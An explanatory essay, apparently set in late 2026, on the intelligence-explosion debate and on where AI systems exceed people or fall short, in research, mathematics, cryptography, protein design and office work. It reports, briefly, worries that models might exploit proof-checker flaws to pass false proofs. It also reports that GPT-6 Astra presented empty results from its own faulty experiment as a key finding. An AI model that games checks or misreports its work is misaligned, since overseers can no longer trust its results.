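The AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no books to learn from. On this view, improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else. Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally exceptional things. It took a whole civilisation to develop AI, so he concludes that no single AI could develop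 a better one.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience, but says this doesn't mean that it needs a lot. The program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky also thinks comparisons between people reveal little about machines, because Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Even the cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't. Large groups also often combine their abilities poorly. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people at chess who planned their moves together online.

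These replies show that Chollet has not proved an explosion impossible. But AlphaGo Zero could generate all the experience it needed because Go has exact rules, and a machine can't learn how a new drug affects patients by playing against itself. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but can take months.

Yudkowsky allows for this, guessing that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. By the earlier formula for waiting, this would mean that today's researchers spend about 2% of their time waiting for experiments.

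Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how self-improving systems have grown in the past. Chollet says that obstacles elsewhere always appear and keep growth linear or S-shaped, as he thinks they have in science. Yudkowsky largely accepts this about recent science but blames human institutions, and points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. In the model, linear growth corresponds to an r of 0 and exponential growth to an r of 1. Neither example shows what r would be for AI, because science and the economy grew partly by adding people, who can't multiply as fast as software.

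### What AI can already do in AI research

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI does the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. For each one, five copies of Claude tried to train the behaviour out of a small language model. Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to decide what to try next.

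Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no difference. The comparison favored the AI, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 methods and so partly reflected luck. But luck can't explain the whole result, because the AI's methods also worked on a test it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

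In the model's terms, this shows a very short generation time for one type of research, but it doesn't give an estimate of r because the AI was not improving itself. A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to Good's argument. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on tests of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can help train a stronger one, though here the training improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its intelligence.

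The short cycle depended on a reliable score. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only in tasks that take days, because each test would take much longer. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) adds that people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

Models have done badly at a related kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already scored. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

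With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not which proposals would have succeeded. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers published later. The models picked similar topics but rarely the same specific approaches, and expert reviewers rated their proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. If models choose poor projects, adding more models speeds up research less, which lowers both λ and r.

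Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4. The leading models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

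Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A forecaster could therefore get a high or a low r from the same experiments, depending on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback, so progress may be slower in research that lacks it.

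Companies' own assessments suggest that AI speeds up research considerably but doesn't yet do all of it. OpenAI, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), compares the effect of GPT-6.2 Astra to giving each of its researchers a highly capable engineer as an assistant. If this doubled the company's research labour and λ were 0.5, progress would be about 1.4 times faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

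The work that AI can't do might determine the overall pace of research. If AI did 80% of the work 100 times faster and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be less than five times faster. If AI did 98% of the work, it would be about 34 times faster. Progress could therefore speed up sharply when models learn to do the last few parts of the job, such as choosing which problems to work on. Even without an intelligence explosion, a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

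## Where AI systems exceed people and where they do not

In late 2026, AI's abilities are very uneven. Models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for more than a century, but even the best models still fail ordinary office tasks.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the expected number by no more than roughly √n. Up to a million, you would expect about 78,630 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below √n, which is 1,000. Computers can confirm this for particular values of n, but only a proof covers all of them.

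On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no accompanying paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

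1. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check rules out mismatches like those in some of OpenAI's October files. The fourth guards against faults in the checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner therefore built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

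Hardly anyone expected the result so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and superforecasters had put the chance that any of the unsolved ones would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the AI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus points out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and argues that AGI would not have needed him. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then went far beyond him. Anthropic reports that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, although it found a related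 new result. By November, Alpöge may have had a better model as well as better ideas, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much each contributed.

Marcus's objection applies less well to other results. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Models can therefore solve some very hard problems by themselves once a person has stated them.

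### The cost of a Fourier transform

The Fourier transform converts samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. Phones and MRI scanners use it. It also speeds up the multiplication of large numbers, as *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains. A program treats the digits of each number as a signal, transforms both, multiplies the matching entries, transforms the result back and carries any excess to the next digit. For two million-digit numbers, the school method takes a trillion small multiplications, while the transform takes roughly 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors.

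Since 1965, the standard method for computing the Fourier transform of N samples has been the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-generated method, published by OpenAI on 6 October, that takes about N (log N)^0.9999999999999 steps. For a million samples, this saves less than one step in a trillion. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed is about N√(log N).

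Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the theorem concerns the number of gates in a circuit, where each gate multiplies two values by constants and adds them. The proof shows how to build a circuit with roughly N√(log N) gates, and then that no circuit can use substantially fewer. Theorists care most about the second result. Earlier proofs of this sort worked only for restricted circuits, such as those in which no constant exceeds 1, while OpenAI's allows any constants. Aaronson was struck by another proof of a minimum, for matrix multiplication, released the same day, because he had not expected that to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

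OpenAI wrote both halves of the Fourier proof in Lean. An outside blogger rebuilt the files in about four hours and found no gaps. The comparison program rejected a version with a deliberately altered exponent.

The practical gain is small. Going from N log N to N√(log N) operations saves a factor of √(log N), which is about 4.5 when N is a million, so even a perfect implementation would be less than five times faster. The operation count also ignores the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time in real programs. According to vitalik.eth, most recent AI-made algorithms are faster only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use. These results are therefore much better evidence of mathematical ability than of usefulness.

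These results also don't look like one company's luck. Aaronson notes that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the algebraic version of P versus NP on the same day, with different numerical bounds. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the models tried and failed to solve.

### Whether mathematicians can follow the proofs

A proof that depended on an idea no person could ever grasp would be evidence of superiority in kind. At first sight, some of the new proofs seem to qualify. Aaronson wrote in October that almost none of OpenAI's results appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

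One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She started reading OpenAI's proof the night it came out and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". She also complained that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Her first impressions suggest that the idea is strange and badly explained, but that people can understand it.

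*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. Two of them prove that smooth solutions to equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time.

| Result | What people can read |
|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Euler equations, which ignore friction | A human-readable proof |
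| Breakdown in the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction | A rough paper whose general strategy is clear |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked on both fluid results. They had announced a related result in September, after spending weeks reworking arguments to which AI had contributed heavily into an acceptable form. Buckmaster explained some of its key ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone. An idea that one mathematician can explain to another that way is within human reach, regardless of who had it first.

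The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take people much longer to understand. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics it uses, though he expects others to simplify it a great deal. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That suggests the proof combines, in a new way, ideas that people at least mostly had already.

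Anyone could follow a single step of the Lean code without understanding why the whole argument works, just as grandmasters can follow each move of a computer's 500-move win without understanding why it wins. The proof has been public for only a few weeks, so nobody can say yet whether it contains an idea that people cannot learn. The evidence so far fits the simpler explanation that understanding takes time and the models are producing proofs faster than people can study them.

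Even a delay could do harm. In early September Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem might spoil it "as a source of further advances". Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the ideas they hoped to develop while solving it. Five days after Tao's warning, OpenAI announced a solution. According to a paper that Torres summarises, the Lean proof released with it does not correspond to the written proof, so mathematicians who study the written proof may be studying an argument that no program has checked.

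The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it solved chess and Go. Mathematics can't be completely solved, because any set of axioms leaves some questions open. Mathematicians could still fall permanently behind AI, studying proofs they had no part in discovering, which would be a very large difference in degree.

### Codes, proteins and forecasts

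A digital signature proves who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the bits in a 128-bit key would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

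As in mathematics, anyone can check a cryptographic attack once they have it. But breaking one scheme does not show that a model could design a better one, and two years of review is very little labour compared with the DeepMind bar. The reviewers may also have missed this weakness because few of them were looking in the right place.

Biology is a harder test because the answer depends on an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models can use reasoning and code to design proteins, which usually requires specialised software. In one case, the goal was to design a small protein that would attach to a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins could interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that interaction.

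凤凰网's news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the laboratory results. The first experiment tested small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. In the other experiments, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies.

| Test | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
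| Rewritten fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

At least one design succeeded for each of the five targets, which is impressive for a model not built for biology. But GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences in the first experiment and to choose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, although the two tests may not have been equally hard. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. None of these tests included human designers. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which must be safe and work in patients.

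Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, too little to distinguish from chance. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025. A tie can mean that the AI has caught up with human skill, or that both teams are close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

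### Ordinary work

The results are much worse on everyday tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marks them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

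Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included so much information that the point was hard to see.

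A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Epoch is also a single small organisation whose standards may be higher than most. But a model that proves new theorems and then mistakes its own error for a discovery lacks something that competent employees have.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes a more favourable view. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. Its gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple mistakes. But this definition leaves out most jobs, because they involve dealing with people or the physical world.

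None of the results above required a machine to do physical work. GPT-6 designed proteins, but OpenAI relied on the company Onava to help test them in a laboratory. No robot can yet do the range of things an ordinary person does with their hands, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen or repairing an old pipe.

Today's models also don't keep learning as an employee does, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. A model can write itself notes and read them later, but notes don't turn a beginner into an expert. This matters most on long projects, where each month's work should build on lessons from the last. The Claude agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of the project until they had a shared graph, and Alpöge kept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on course.

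### Each domain against the DeepMind bar

| Domain | Where the best AI stands |
|---|---|
| Exactly stated problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Above whole fields on many problems |
| Finding weaknesses in codes | Above individual experts, and in HAWK's case above two years of review |
| Protein design | Close to specialised software, with no direct test against people |
| Forecasting | Level with a team of ten professionals |
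| Research and office work on a computer | Below a competent employee overall |
| Learning on the job and managing long projects | Below people |
| Physical work | Below people |

Mathematics is the only field in which AI comes near the bar of 100,000 person-years of work. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, and 500 mathematicians working on nothing else for all that time would have put in 83,500 person-years. So even this proof doesn't establish that AI has met the bar, particularly as a person guided it. On the other hand, no human field has ever settled hundreds of open problems in a few months.

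The bar also covers virtually all tasks, and the lower half of the table includes most of the work that people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence", meaning a mix of superhuman strengths and surprising weaknesses, describes this pattern well. Whether the pattern will last depends on why mathematics came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so that models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

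The evidence supports part of each view. Models do best where a program can check the answer in seconds, and Epoch's clearly defined tasks fit this pattern. Proteins can be tested too, but each round of testing needs a laboratory, so a model gets far less practice. Models are also improving at tasks that cannot be checked exactly, such as making a clear graphic or writing a sensible research plan. When an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his job to AI in February, it failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.
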